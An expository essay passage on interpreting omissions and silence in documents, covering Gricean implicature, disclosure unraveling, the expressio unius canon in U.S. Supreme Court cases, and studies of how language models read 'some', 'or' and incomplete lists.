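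Hahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 73 students and staff at Cardiff University, on topics such as privatised transport and cloning. They varied the quality of the source instead of the number of studies. On a scale from 0 to 10, arguments from a reliable source averaged 5.58 and arguments from an unreliable one 3.21. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27, a much smaller difference. The listener's earlier opinion had even less effect.

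Their second experiment is closer to the problem of reading documents. They begin with the example of a staff picnic whose organiser says that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. This is no reason to expect Smith if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but it is a good reason if everyone else who isn't coming has written to say so. The researchers call this completeness of the replies epistemic closure, and argue that it comes in degrees.

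In a test of this idea, 72 undergraduates rated arguments based on a library catalogue, a train timetable, a newspaper archive and a set of medical notes. Some arguments relied on what the source stated and others on what it left out. Direct statements were always more convincing than omissions, but the size of the difference varied by source. For the library catalogue, participants gave an average rating of 6.16 to the argument that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue didn't list it as missing. They gave 4.0 to the argument that a book was not on the shelf because the catalogue didn't list it as there. This is probably because library users expect a catalogue to mark the books that are out.

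The study supports the claim that people treat some silences as more informative than others. It is weaker evidence that the completeness of the sources is the reason, because the four sources also differed in subject matter and the researchers did not vary how complete any one of them was.

What silence implies also depends on the speaker's motives. In *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) had 325 British adults read about a politician who ignored a question about a tax reform. Participants took silence about whether the reform had made the nation richer as a sign that it hadn't, but silence about whether it had worsened the nation's debt as a sign that it had. They drew stronger conclusions when the politician was the finance minister, who would know, and when the question came up in Parliament, where lying was illegal. A separate group estimated the politician's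 knowledge and motives, and a Bayesian model based on those estimates explained 98% of the variation between the eight average answers.

A second study, about office misconduct, fitted the model less well. When a man's enemy refused to say whether the man had done something wrong, participants drew stronger conclusions from the silence at a party than at an official enquiry, the opposite of what the model predicts. Young and colleagues suspect that loyalty between coworkers plays a part, but they have not found a version of the model that reproduces the result. They also lost almost half of their data to a programming error.

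Still, the main idea applies to many documents written to persuade. A toymaker would like to print "safe for children under three" on the box and may face penalties for printing it falsely. If the box doesn't have those words, a parent should suspect that the toy isn't safe for a two-year-old.

### What writers leave out because it is obvious

Sometimes the absence of a statement is evidence that it is true. A nurse's note on a hospital ward seldom records that the patient was breathing, because every reader will assume it, but it would almost certainly record a fall. If the note mentions neither, a reader should conclude that the patient was breathing and did not fall.

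The same formula covers cases where silence makes a statement more likely, because the likelihood ratio can be above 1. Suppose Ana wants to know whether a hotel has hot water, and 90% of similar hotels do. Guests mention hot water in 5% of reviews when it works and in 60% when it doesn't. A review that doesn't mention it is more than twice as likely if the water is hot (95% against 40%), so it raises the probability of hot water from 90% to about 96%. A model that took the silence to mean there was no hot water would send Ana to look for another hotel.

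How often people write about something is a poor guide to how often it happens, a pattern researchers call reporting bias. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) describes the trouble this caused for programs that tried to learn common sense by counting statements in text. The word "murdered" turns up far more often than "exhaled", although everyone exhales and very few people commit murder. A program that took the counts at face value would conclude that murder is more common than exhaling.

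Language models also learn from text, so they might inherit the bias. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that the models of the time partly made up for it. The models gave more plausible estimates than simple counting did for ordinary things that people rarely mention, but overestimated very rare things. Paik and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked people and models about the typical colours of everyday objects. The text-only models' answers were closer to the colours people write about than to the colours people reported. Models trained on both images and text did better.

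Those models are now several generations old, and the studies tested their general knowledge of the world, not how they interpreted omissions in a particular document. But a model still needs such knowledge to interpret the nurse's note. It has to know both that patients are normally breathing and that nurses don't normally write it down. The first is easy to learn from textbooks, but the second is harder to learn from the notes, because nurses don't record why they left something out.

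## What an author's choice of words implies

An author can mention a subject and still leave something unsaid about it. Suppose an expense auditor writes to her manager, "Some of the March claims have receipts." The manager will probably conclude that some of them don't. But she hasn't said so, and her sentence would still be true if every claim had a receipt, because "some" literally means "at least one".

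Linguists call this kind of conclusion an implicature. The speaker conveys it without literally stating it, and the listener infers it from the choice of words. The auditor could cancel it by adding "in fact, all of them do", which would be slightly odd but not contradictory. Adding "in fact, none of them do" would contradict the meaning of "some".

### From "some" to "not all"

The philosopher Paul Grice explained implicatures by assuming that people in conversation are trying to cooperate, and he described this cooperation as a set of maxims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, these include the maxim of quantity, which is to be as informative as required and no more, and the maxim of quality, which is to try to say what is true.

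*Development of Quantitative and Temporal Scalar Implicatures in a Felicity Judgment Task* applies these maxims to a research leader who comments that some of John's ideas were interesting. The same reasoning works for the auditor's email:

1. The auditor could have written "All of the March claims have receipts", which is more informative and which the manager would want to know.
2. The auditor didn't write it.
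3. An auditor who believed it would have written it, so the auditor does not believe that all the claims have receipts.
4. The auditor knows whether all the claims have receipts.
5. So the auditor believes that not all of them do.

The fourth step is the competence assumption, that the author knew whether the unsaid statement was true. Without it the argument stops at step 3, because the author may not believe the statement only for lack of knowledge. An auditor who has opened only half of the claims can't honestly write "all", so "some" may be the most informative true word. The manager could then infer only that the auditor isn't sure about "all".

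In symbols, if B means "the auditor believes" and p means "all the claims have receipts", the first three steps give not-B(p). The competence assumption adds that either B(p) or B(not-p), so B(not-p) follows. To conclude that some receipts are missing, the manager also has to assume that the auditor is right.

The word "or" works the same way. If a colleague says that Ana took a taxi or a bus, a listener usually infers that she didn't take both, since the colleague could have said "and".

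The first step can fail too. If the manager had asked only whether anybody still bothers with receipts, "some" would be a complete answer and would imply nothing about the rest. The stronger statement must also have been easy for the author to make. In *Quantity Implicatures*, Geurts discusses John Stuart Mill's example "I saw some of your children today", where replacing "some" with "all" gives a stronger statement of about the same complexity, so brevity can't explain the speaker's choice of "some".

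### When the author has seen only part of the evidence

If the competence assumption matters to real readers, they should stop inferring "not all" when they know the speaker hasn't seen everything. Goodman and Stuhlmüller tested this in *Knowledge and Implicature* (2013) with fifty people recruited online. In one scenario, letters to Laura's company almost always contain checks, and three have arrived today. Laura says on the phone that she has looked at one, two or all three letters, and that some of the letters have checks inside. Participants divided $100 among the possible numbers of checks, from zero to three, according to how confident they were in each.

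When Laura had looked at all three letters, participants bet much less on three checks than on two, as the implicature predicts. When she had looked at only one or two letters, they did not bet significantly more on two checks than on three, and they bet significantly more on three checks than participants did when she had looked at all three.

This analysis left out many answers because participants didn't always believe that Laura's knowledge was limited. Even when she had looked at only two letters, they bet an average of $34.80 that she knew exactly how many of the three had checks. Perhaps they thought she had found out some other way. The main comparison kept only the trials in which a participant bet at least $70 that Laura knew, or didn't know, as the scenario intended.

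In a second experiment, Laura said how many of the letters had checks inside. When she had looked at two of the three letters and said that one had a check, participants bet more on a total of one check than on three, but not more than on two. This makes sense because one of the letters she opened had no check, and the unopened letter might have had one.

Goodman and Stuhlmüller explain these results with a model in which the listener considers how likely the speaker would be to choose those words in each possible situation. In a simplified version, zero, one, two and three checks are equally likely beforehand, and Laura can say only "none", "some" or "all". If she has opened all three letters and found three checks, "all" identifies the number exactly, while "some" leaves three possibilities. In the model's simplest setting, she is therefore three times as likely to say "all" as "some".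 If she has found one or two checks, she always says "some". A listener who hears "some" therefore assigns three checks a probability of ¼ ÷ (1 + 1 + ¼), or about 11%.

If Laura has opened only two of the three letters, she can't say "all" even if both have checks, so her choice of "some" no longer counts against three checks. She says "some" whenever she has found at least one check, which makes the probability of three checks 1 ÷ (⅔ + 1 + 1), or about 38%. A listener who took "some" to mean only "at least one" would put it at 33%.

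Later experiments confirmed the main result. Zhang, Bergen and colleagues (2023) ran four preregistered studies with similar scenarios in *Scalar Implicature is Sensitive to Contextual Alternatives*, and asked participants how likely it was that not all of the items had the property. The average answers were between 40% and 45% when the speaker had examined only part of the set, and between 61% and 65% when the speaker had examined all of it. Even when a speaker who had examined the whole set said "some", people were far from certain that not all of the items had the property, perhaps because the scenarios told them that nearly all such items have it.

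In some conditions, Zhang and colleagues also had the speaker often give exact numbers in similar sentences, such as "2 of today's rooms have working smoke detectors". When such a speaker had seen only part of the set and said "some", the average rating for "not all" was 5 to 10 points higher. A person who usually gives numbers and has opened two letters would probably have said "two" if both had checks. The researchers predicted that the habit would matter only when the speaker's knowledge was partial, and this pattern was clear in two of the four experiments.

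Not every study supports the view that readers reason about the author in this way. *The Cost of the Epistemic Step* reviews the evidence, including a picture-matching experiment by Dieuleveut and colleagues that gives some support to a rival theory, in which grammar itself can strengthen "some" to "some but not all". But a reader deciding what to believe still has to consider what the author knew. If Laura has opened only two of the three letters, her remark can't be good evidence about the third.

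### Authors who would rather not say

Grice's explanation assumes that the author wants to inform the reader. But a company describing its own product may want to hide some facts. In papers from 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that such an author may be unable to hide anything by keeping quiet, because readers will assume the worst.

Suppose inspectors score hotel kitchens from 1 to 5, each score is equally common, and hotels can choose whether to print theirs in a brochure. Every hotel wants Ana, a prospective guest, to think its kitchen is clean. If she assumes that a hotel with no printed score is average, she will guess 3. Hotels with a 4 or a 5 will then print their scores to look better. The remaining hotels have 1s, 2s and 3s, which average 2, so the 3s are now better off printing theirs. That lowers the average to 1.5, so the 2s print theirs as well.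 Only the 1s have nothing to gain from printing, so Ana should read a missing score as a 1. Economists call this unraveling.

The argument holds only if the hotel has a score and Ana knows that it has one. Printing the score must cost nothing, and the hotel must be unable to get away with printing a false one. Ana must also know which scores hotels want her to believe they have, and both sides must follow the reasoning to the end.

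The first assumption is the competence assumption again, and relaxing it changes the answer a lot. Suppose half of the hotels have never had an inspection, and their kitchens are no better or worse on average than the others. Hotels that scored a 1 or a 2 can now leave out their scores and be mistaken for uninspected ones. Out of every ten hotels, five have no score, one has a 1 and one has a 2, so the average quality of the hotels that don't print a score is (5 × 3 + 1 + 2) ÷ 7, or about 2.6. A hotel with a 3 will still print its score, but a hotel with a 2 won't. A missing score is still bad news, but much less so than before.

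Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the basic argument in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for a closer guess, while the player with the secret earned more for a higher one. Players with the secret generally reported high numbers but often withheld low ones, which earned them more because many guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence. Those who expected generous guesses withheld more. The guessers' mistake was worst when they didn't get repeated feedback.

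A model that helps Ana choose a hotel should treat a missing score with more suspicion than these guessers did if it has information that every hotel has a score and may print it for free. That suspicion would be misplaced with the expense register. The finance department has no obvious reason to hide Ana's taxi, so a missing line there depends much more on how the department keeps its records than on its motives.

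### How models read "some" and "or"

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much they write. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, studied how this reasoning affects the way models read "some" and "or". In a typical question, a speaker says "Some teenagers criticize Guy", and the model has to decide whether the speaker believes that not all teenagers criticize Guy. Answering "yes" draws the implicature, while "no" follows the literal meaning. The researchers asked each model the same questions with its reasoning off and on, or at low and high effort.

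With more reasoning, 30 of the 40 open models drew the implicature less often for "some", "or" or both. Among the larger ones, Qwen3-32B changed the most. It took "some" to mean "not all" 51.3 percentage points less often, and "or" to mean "not both" 46.5 points less often. These figures come from only a few dozen questions, but a larger set with 300 for each word gave falls of 55.6 and 52.7 points. GPT-5 also became more literal, by 20.6 points on "some" and 18.8 on "or".

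Of the other ten open models, four moved in the opposite direction, five showed no significant change, and one became more literal only when it had to answer yes or no. DeepSeek-V4, which the researchers tested separately, also drew the implicature of "some" more often when it reasoned. So the effect is common, but longer reasoning doesn't always produce it.

The answers also depended on the form of the question. In a second version, the researchers asked the model to assume the first sentence was true and choose whether the second must be true, may be true or false, or must be false. The table shows how reasoning changed the share of "not all" answers in each version.

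| Model | Yes/no question | Three-way question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 points | −38.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −34.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −16.7 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −6.2 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | +10.3 | −22.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | −5.1 |

With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to draw the implicature more often when that means answering "yes", and less often when the question is reworded so that it means answering "no". Much of the rise came from a growing tendency to say "yes", which also appeared when the researchers removed the speaker's sentence. This tendency can't explain GPT-5's fall, because GPT-5 also became more inclined to say "yes", which should have raised its score.

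The three-way question avoids this problem, but it is about what must be true, and "some" doesn't logically guarantee "not all". A model that picks "may be true or false" is correct, so a fall on this question isn't much of a failure. The yes/no question is about what the speaker believes, which is closer to what a reader of a document needs to know.

Results for smaller and older models also depend on how they are tested. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) compared the probabilities that models assigned to possible interpretations with their answers to explicit questions. Qwen2 models scored very low when measured by probabilities, but in several cases scored almost perfectly when they had to choose between two interpretations.

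Kou and colleagues also looked at where in the reasoning the change happens. They cut off a model's written reasoning at various points and made it answer immediately. Qwen3-8B gave the "not all" answer on 35.8% of the questions with no reasoning, 52.0% after 128 tokens, and 1.1% by the end. Its reasoning seemed to lead first toward the everyday meaning and then away from it. Qwen3-32B showed the later fall but no early rise.

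How the reasoning began also affected the answers. When the researchers opened it with a sentence about what the speaker intended to convey, Qwen3-32B answered "not all" 29.5% of the time, up from 15.4% but still well below its 65.4% without reasoning. The same sentence raised Qwen3.5-9B's rate from 1.3% to 44.9%, slightly above its rate without reasoning.

More reasoning made the models worse mostly at interpreting the implied meaning of words that also have a precise use in logic. They often became better at understanding indirect answers, such as "I wore gloves" in reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?"

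Whether "some" implies "not all" depends on what the writer knew. Say a colleague writes "Some of the tests failed" and Ana asks a model whether any passed. If the colleague had seen all the results, the model should answer yes, and "unknown" would be under-closure, which means inferring too little from what the document leaves unsaid. But if the tests were still running when the colleague wrote, "unknown" is the right answer.

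### Do models consider what the author knew?

To test whether models make this distinction, Kou and colleagues wrote fifty scenarios in which a speaker had checked either every object or only some of them. A panel with doctoral-level training reviewed 24 of these without seeing the intended answers. The reviewers agreed that if all the objects had the property, saying "some" was misleading whenever the speaker had checked every object and fine whenever the speaker hadn't.

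Most of the models made little use of this information. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B's answers differed by only 4.2 points between the two kinds of scenario. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, whose answers differed by 84.0 points at low effort and 62.5 points at high effort.

A small difference can have two causes. A model may draw the inference every time and ignore the limits of the speaker's knowledge, or it may read "some" literally every time and so have no inference to withdraw. The second would fit Qwen3-32B's behavior on the other questions. It is less dangerous, because the model says "unknown" too often but doesn't claim that something is false. In either case, the model differs from Goodman and Stuhlmüller's participants, who changed their interpretation when they learned how many letters Laura had opened.

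An older experiment with pictures had a similar result. Cho and Maeng (2025), in *The influence of visual and linguistic cues on ignorance inference*, showed GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro eight boxes, four of which visibly contained apples. Sometimes all the boxes were open, and sometimes two were closed. "There are at least four apples" suggests that the speaker doesn't know the exact number, so it suits the picture with closed boxes better. Both models responded more to the wording than to whether any boxes were closed. These models are long out of date, but the phrase is useful to readers because an author who writes "at least four incidents" has probably signalled that the count may be incomplete.

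### Implicatures that an author takes back

Authors sometimes cancel an implicature a sentence or two later, and readers need to notice when they do. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, collected 271 implicatures with remarks that cancel them. In one, a speaker complains that some places "really nail them for tax", which suggests that not all places do, and then adds "I think they all do that now." The researchers asked models whether the suggested interpretation was true before and after the cancelling remark, and compared the results with ratings from 90 people recruited online.

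Several models recognised all 46 implicatures from "some", as people did. But the researchers also asked the models about the interpretations without showing them what the speaker had said, and Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still got all 46 right. This isn't very surprising, because it is usually safe to guess that some, but not all, places do something. Llama did slightly worse, at 96%, when it could see the speaker's words. A high score on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a model has inferred anything from the word "some".

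The same check casts doubt on other scores. One test uses implicatures from real telephone conversations. In a typical example, a speaker mentions living close to a golf course, which suggests that the family plays golf there. People scored 78%, GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored 44%, and the tiny Gemma 3 4B scored 70%. But Gemma accepted 92% of the interpretations even without seeing the conversation, so it probably outscored GPT-5.4 because it tends to agree, not because it understood the conversations better.

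In the telephone conversations, people lowered their rating after 92% of the cancelling remarks, but GPT-5.4 with reasoning did so after only 36%. The model's low score may partly reflect the scoring method. The researchers estimated its confidence from ten answers to each question. If it had rejected an implicature all ten times before the cancelling remark, its confidence couldn't fall any further, and this counted as a failure. The model accepted fewer than half of these implicatures in the first place. For implicatures from "some", where this problem mattered less, it scored 94%.

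Kou and colleagues repeated part of this test with Qwen3-8B. Longer reasoning made the model better at noticing when a speaker cancelled the implicature that "some" means "not all" (from 46% to 94%), but worse at recognising the implicature itself (from 100% to 65%). The improvement may have come from the model inferring "not all" less readily.

### From a sentence to a document

None of these experiments shows how a model would interpret the silence about taxis in a sixty-page travel policy. When the auditor writes "some", the manager knows that the auditor could have written "all", which is just as short. Mentioning taxis would have taken a whole sentence, and the policy's author also left out thousands of other true sentences. The author had a good reason to omit most of them, since under Grice's maxim writers should also say no more than readers need. Adding an item to a list is much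 easier than adding a sentence, which is partly why lawyers more readily draw conclusions from what a list omits, under the canon of expressio unius.

Geurts argues in a separate paper that readers can derive some implicatures only from several statements taken together. Grice's best-known example, which Zhang and colleagues retell, is a letter of recommendation. Saying that Mr. X has attended tutorials regularly is mild praise in most settings, but if the letter says nothing else, the reader will conclude that the writer doesn't think much of Mr. X. A model given only that sentence, and not told that it was the whole letter, would have no reason to draw this conclusion. A test made up of single sentences therefore can't measure whether a model would draw it from the complete letter.

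The competence assumption is also harder to check in a document. Laura tells her listener how many letters she has opened just before she says "some". In a building inspection report, the sentence "Some of the smoke detectors on the third floor work" may be on page 30, while the note that the inspector could enter only five of the twelve rooms is on page 2. A reader who has seen the note shouldn't infer that any of the detectors are broken. A model given only an excerpt from page 30 lacks this information, and even a model given the whole report has to connect the two pages. Kou and colleagues found that most models made little use of such information when it was right next to the sentence, so there is no good reason to expect them to do better when it is 28 pages away.

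## When a list excludes what it does not name

The sentence in Ana's travel policy about train fares, hotel rooms and meals is a list, so the canon *expressio unius est exclusio alterius* may apply to it. The standard English version, as stated in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chevron U. S. A. Inc. v. Echazabal* (2002), is that expressing one item of an "associated group or series excludes another left unmentioned". Canons are guides to interpretation, and a judge may decide that one doesn't fit the case.

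The policy lists train fares, hotel rooms and meals, which are all ordinary costs of a business trip. A taxi fare is one too, but the policy doesn't name it, so under the canon the company doesn't pay for taxis. The canon has no bearing on whether the company will buy Ana a laptop, because no one would expect a list of travel costs to include a laptop.

Chief Justice John Roberts gives a simpler example in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. SW General, Inc.* (2017). A sign at a zoo invites visitors to see the elephant, lion, hippo and giraffe, and an added notice says the giraffe is sick. Visitors will assume that the other three are well, because the keepers know how all four animals are doing and would have mentioned a sick lion. Readers use much the same reasoning when they take "some" to mean "not all".

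Courts read a list as excluding an unnamed item only if the named items form a group in which that item would naturally appear and the circumstances suggest that the author left it out on purpose. Judges who agree on these two conditions still disagree about whether a particular list meets them.

### Eight factors out of ten

The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this inference in *Esteras v. United States* (2025). Edgardo Esteras had served a year in prison for a heroin conspiracy and was on supervised release, living outside prison under conditions. After police arrested him for domestic violence, a judge found that he had broken those conditions and sent him back to prison for 24 months, twice the top of the recommended range. The judge based the sentence partly on the need to "promote respect for the law".

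Federal law lists ten factors for judges to consider when they sentence someone. The judge's phrase comes from the factor on retribution, meaning the punishment a person deserves for the crime. But the provision on revoking supervised release lists only eight of the ten, leaving out retribution and "the kinds of sentences available".

By seven votes to two, the Court held that judges may not consider retribution for the original crime when they revoke supervised release. The ten factors were an established series, so a drafter who listed eight of them had almost certainly seen the other two. One of those two, the kinds of sentences available, doesn't matter when supervised release is the only thing at issue, which explains its omission and leaves retribution as the only significant one. The neighbouring provisions on probation, fines and imprisonment each refer to all ten factors. Leaving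 out retribution also made sense, since supervised release is supposed to help people return to ordinary life.

The travel policy on its own offers nothing like this, because its author did not copy three items from an official list of ten travel costs. But suppose last year's policy covered "train fares, taxis, hotel rooms and meals", and this year's repeats everything except taxis. Then somebody probably deleted the word, and Ana should expect to pay for her own taxi. Before applying the canon, a model should therefore look for a longer list in a related document, such as an earlier version of the policy, a sister company's policy, or a claim form with a row for taxis.

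### Excluded from what?

Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented in Esteras with Justice Neil Gorsuch, agreed that the list of eight was complete, but only as a list of the factors that a judge *must* consider. In his view, judges remained free to consider others. He imagined telling his law clerks to finish six of twelve memos by the end of the week. They would infer that the other six could wait, but not that he had forbidden them to write a seventh.

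Justice Amy Coney Barrett replied for the majority that considerations compete in a way that memos don't. In her example, a judge asks a clerk for a recommendation based on a law's text, context and structure and on earlier cases. The clerk finds that these all favour reversing the lower court, then reads some social science and recommends the opposite. Barrett thought this clerk had disobeyed. She also pointed out that a judge can consider a listed factor and give it no weight, so the difference between "must consider" and "may consider" is very small, and on Alito's reading Congress would have had little reason to leave retribution out.

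Barrett's argument is persuasive about sentencing, but reimbursing taxis is more like writing extra memos, because paying for Ana's taxi doesn't stop the company from paying for her train. The policy may therefore list only the costs that the company always repays, and managers may be free to approve others. Even if a model is confident that the list is complete, it should consider whether this shows only that the policy doesn't entitle Ana to a taxi, or also that the company won't pay for one. The second claim is stronger and needs more evidence.

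### Three lists that excluded less than they seemed to

Mario Echazabal worked for contractors at a Chevron oil refinery. Chevron twice offered him a job and twice withdrew the offer because a medical examination showed liver damage that the refinery's chemicals might make worse. Chevron later asked the contractor to move him, the contractor laid him off, and he sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act. The Act allows employers to set requirements that are "job-related and consistent with business necessity", and adds that these "may include" a requirement that a worker not endanger other people in the workplace. It doesn't mention workers who endanger only themselves. A federal regulation let employers turn those workers away too, and Echazabal argued that the Act had ruled this out by naming only the danger to others.

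An appeals court agreed with him, but the Supreme Court gave three reasons why the canon didn't apply:

- The words "may include" introduce an example, and the category around the example is broad.
- Danger to oneself and danger to others were not an established pair. One agency had mentioned both in a regulation under an older law, but other agencies interpreted that law too, so Congress had not clearly broken up a standard set.
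- The argument had no natural stopping point. The Act also doesn't mention workers who endanger people *outside* the workplace, and Congress can't have meant to stop employers from turning them away.

The third reason suggests that a model can easily check the inference by applying it to other things the document leaves out. If the travel policy excludes taxis because it doesn't name them, it also excludes buses, parking and visas. A company that sends its staff abroad is unlikely to expect them to buy their own visas. If it pays for visas without listing them, the list is incomplete, and the argument against taxis is much weaker.

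In Barnhart v. Peabody Coal, the U.S. Supreme Court (2003) dealt with a situation that the law's drafters had probably never imagined. Congress had made coal companies pay for retired miners' health benefits and told a government commissioner to assign each retiree to a company before October 1, 1993. The commissioner did not assign about 10,000 retirees until after the deadline, including 330 assigned to Peabody and Eastern Associated Coal. The companies argued that the late assignments were invalid.

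Each company also paid a share of the cost of retirees who had no assigned company, in proportion to the number of retirees assigned to it by the deadline. The law named two reasons for adjusting these shares later: a successful appeal against an assignment, and a company going out of business. In one of their arguments, the coal companies used the canon to claim that Congress, by naming two reasons, had excluded late assignment as a third.

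Justice David Souter, writing for the Court, disagreed. A reader should infer an exclusion only if it is fair to suppose that the lawmakers thought of the unnamed case and decided against it. Lawmakers who set a deadline may well not have thought about what should happen if an official missed it. If Congress had wanted to stop the commissioner from finishing the job a few months late, which would be a strange rule, it would have said so. Similarly, a travel policy that lets staff rebook a flight if they are ill or if the client cancels the meeting gives little indication of what its author would want if a volcano closed the airport.

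In SW General, the government lost because there was a better explanation for why a law named one provision and not the others. The law, passed in 1998, provides three main ways to fill a vacant senior federal post temporarily. The first assistant takes over automatically, unless the President chooses either an official whom the Senate has confirmed for another post or a senior employee of the agency. A later clause bars most people from holding the post temporarily while they are the President's nominee for the permanent job. That clause begins "Notwithstanding subsection (a)(1)", which is the paragraph about first assistants.

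Lafe Solomon had become acting general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board as a senior employee, and he stayed on after President Obama nominated him for the permanent job. The Board argued that the bar applied only to first assistants because the clause named only the paragraph on them. Roberts answered that only the first of the three paragraphs *orders* somebody to serve. It provides that the first assistant "shall perform" the duties, which contradicts a rule that the same person may not, so the drafters had to settle which rule would apply. The other paragraphs only give the President a choice, so they don't contradict the bar.

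Roberts compared the clause to an announcement by a radio station that it plays hits from the 1960s, 70s and 80s but, notwithstanding its 60s hits, plays no British bands. Nobody would tune in expecting British bands from the 70s. But Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, thought the bar conflicted equally with all the ways of filling a post, and that naming only one of them was a deliberate choice. She added that more than a hundred nominees had stayed on in the same way, apparently without objection from the Senate.

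Suppose Ana's company policy reads, "Even when the travel office books the hotel, employees must keep all receipts." The author mentions hotels because staff might think the travel office already has those receipts. The sentence doesn't excuse Ana from keeping her train receipt.

### Other ways to treat the unnamed case

A reader can also reason by analogy. The company pays for trains so that its staff can get to meetings, and a taxi from the station serves the same purpose, so the company should pay for the taxi too. In his dissent, Alito adapts an old example, a park sign that bans vehicles powered by gasoline or electricity. Under the canon, ordinary bicycles are allowed. Somebody reasoning by analogy would first ask why the park bans motor vehicles. If the problem is fumes, bicycles are fine, but if it is speed, the reason for the ban may apply to a racing cyclist as much as to a moped.

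The canon excludes taxis only if they are similar enough to the listed costs that the author would have thought of them, while analogy includes them because of that same similarity. So a taxi's resemblance to a train doesn't show whether the list covers taxis. Knowing whether the author considered taxis, and what the list is for, helps much more.

The wording around a list often makes the choice easier. Under another canon, *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), general words at the end of a list cover only things similar to the specific ones before them. If a policy covers "train fares, hotel rooms, meals and other expenses", a taxi fare counts but a new suit probably doesn't, even if Ana bought it for the trip. Drafters often write "including without limitation" to show that the items listed are only examples.

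| Wording of the policy | Does the company pay for a taxi? |
|---|---|
| "only train fares, hotel rooms and meals" | No, and the reader doesn't need the canon |
| "train fares, hotel rooms and meals" | No, if both conditions of the canon hold; otherwise the policy leaves it open |
| "train fares, hotel rooms, meals and other expenses" | Yes, since a taxi fare is the same kind of cost |
| "travel costs, including without limitation train fares, hotel rooms and meals" | Yes, if a taxi fare is a travel cost |
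| "costs that a manager approves, which may include train fares, hotel rooms and meals" | Only if a manager approves it |

A list can be complete without the word "only". In Esteras, the appeals court ruled against the defendant partly because Congress hadn't used that word, but the Supreme Court set the judgment aside and sent the case back. Contrasts within a document still matter. If the section on meals has "including without limitation" and the section on transport doesn't, the transport list is more likely to be complete. Alito used a contrast of this kind against the majority, which had inferred that judges couldn't consider a factor missing from the list. He argued that Congress would have forbidden the factor expressly if it had wanted to, because elsewhere in the same law it expressly told judges not to imprison people in order to rehabilitate them.

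### Do drafters think about what they omit?

The main objection to the canon is that people who write lists don't consider everything they leave out. They copy old documents, add items in response to recent complaints, and stop when the list looks long enough. If so, an item is missing because the drafters didn't think of it, and a reader is wrong to treat the omission as a decision.

Defenders of the canon can reply that it works as a convention, and that everyone benefits from a predictable rule. If drafters know that readers will treat a plain list as complete, they can add "including without limitation" when they don't want that. A drafter who knows the convention and leaves the phrase out has accepted that reading, even without thinking about taxis in particular.

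This is a good defence when drafters and readers both know the rule, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because drafters can also forget to add the phrase. Barrett wrote in Esteras that the missing word "only" didn't matter, because Congress cannot anticipate every future dispute and so courts shouldn't demand perfect drafting. But if lawmakers can fail to foresee a dispute about "only", they can also fail to foresee one about an item missing from a list. Her argument succeeds because the drafters in that case had a series of ten factors in front of them, and it would be much weaker for a list somebody wrote from memory.

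How widely people follow this convention is an empirical question. Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman have surveyed congressional drafters about canons of interpretation, and Kevin Tobia, Brian Slocum and Victoria Nourse have studied how lay readers understand them. Drafters' answers help us judge whether an omission was likely to be deliberate, and lay readers' answers help us predict how the people who must follow a rule will understand it. The office manager who wrote Ana's travel policy is not much like either group, and may never have heard of the canon or had a lawyer to suggest "including without limitation". A model should therefore put more weight on omissions from a contract that two law firms negotiated than on omissions from a page of staff guidance.

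### Giving the canon to a model

Developers also write rules for AI models in ordinary language, and these raise the same problems of interpretation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested whether canons would make models interpret such rules more consistently. The researchers adapted 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023, and asked five open models whether a chatbot's replies in real conversations complied with these principles. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations.

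The researchers took the five principles that caused the most disagreement and added one of twelve instructions, most based on legal canons, to the prompt. Their version of expressio unius, called Negative Implication, is an instruction to treat any explicit list as exclusive and to presume that the author intentionally left out whatever is missing. It includes the canon's conclusion but neither of the conditions that courts attach to it.

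They also tested a related canon, called Omitted Case, under which a matter the text neither states nor implies falls outside it. The difference matters to Ana because the handbook's general clause on reasonable costs can still cover her taxi fare if taxis only fall outside the travel policy. If the policy excludes taxis, the company can argue that the specific exclusion overrides the general clause.

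The table shows the average disagreement among the five models over 5,000 conversations. The score for a single conversation is 0 if all five agree, about 0.72 if one differs from the rest, and about 0.97 if they split three to two.

| Principle, shortened | No instruction | Negative Implication | Omitted Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
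| Show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Avoid unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

Negative Implication produced more agreement than any of the other eleven instructions on the principles about equality and human control. It had almost no effect on the last two principles. The equality principle contains a real list, but the human control principle names only two things and improved almost as much, so the list may not explain the gain. The second principle has no list at all, so it is unclear what the models did differently when they followed the instruction.

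Models can also agree on a wrong answer. If all five decided that a policy excludes taxis, their disagreement would be 0 even if the policy contained the words "including without limitation". He and colleagues measured consistency and had no correct answers to compare the judgements with.

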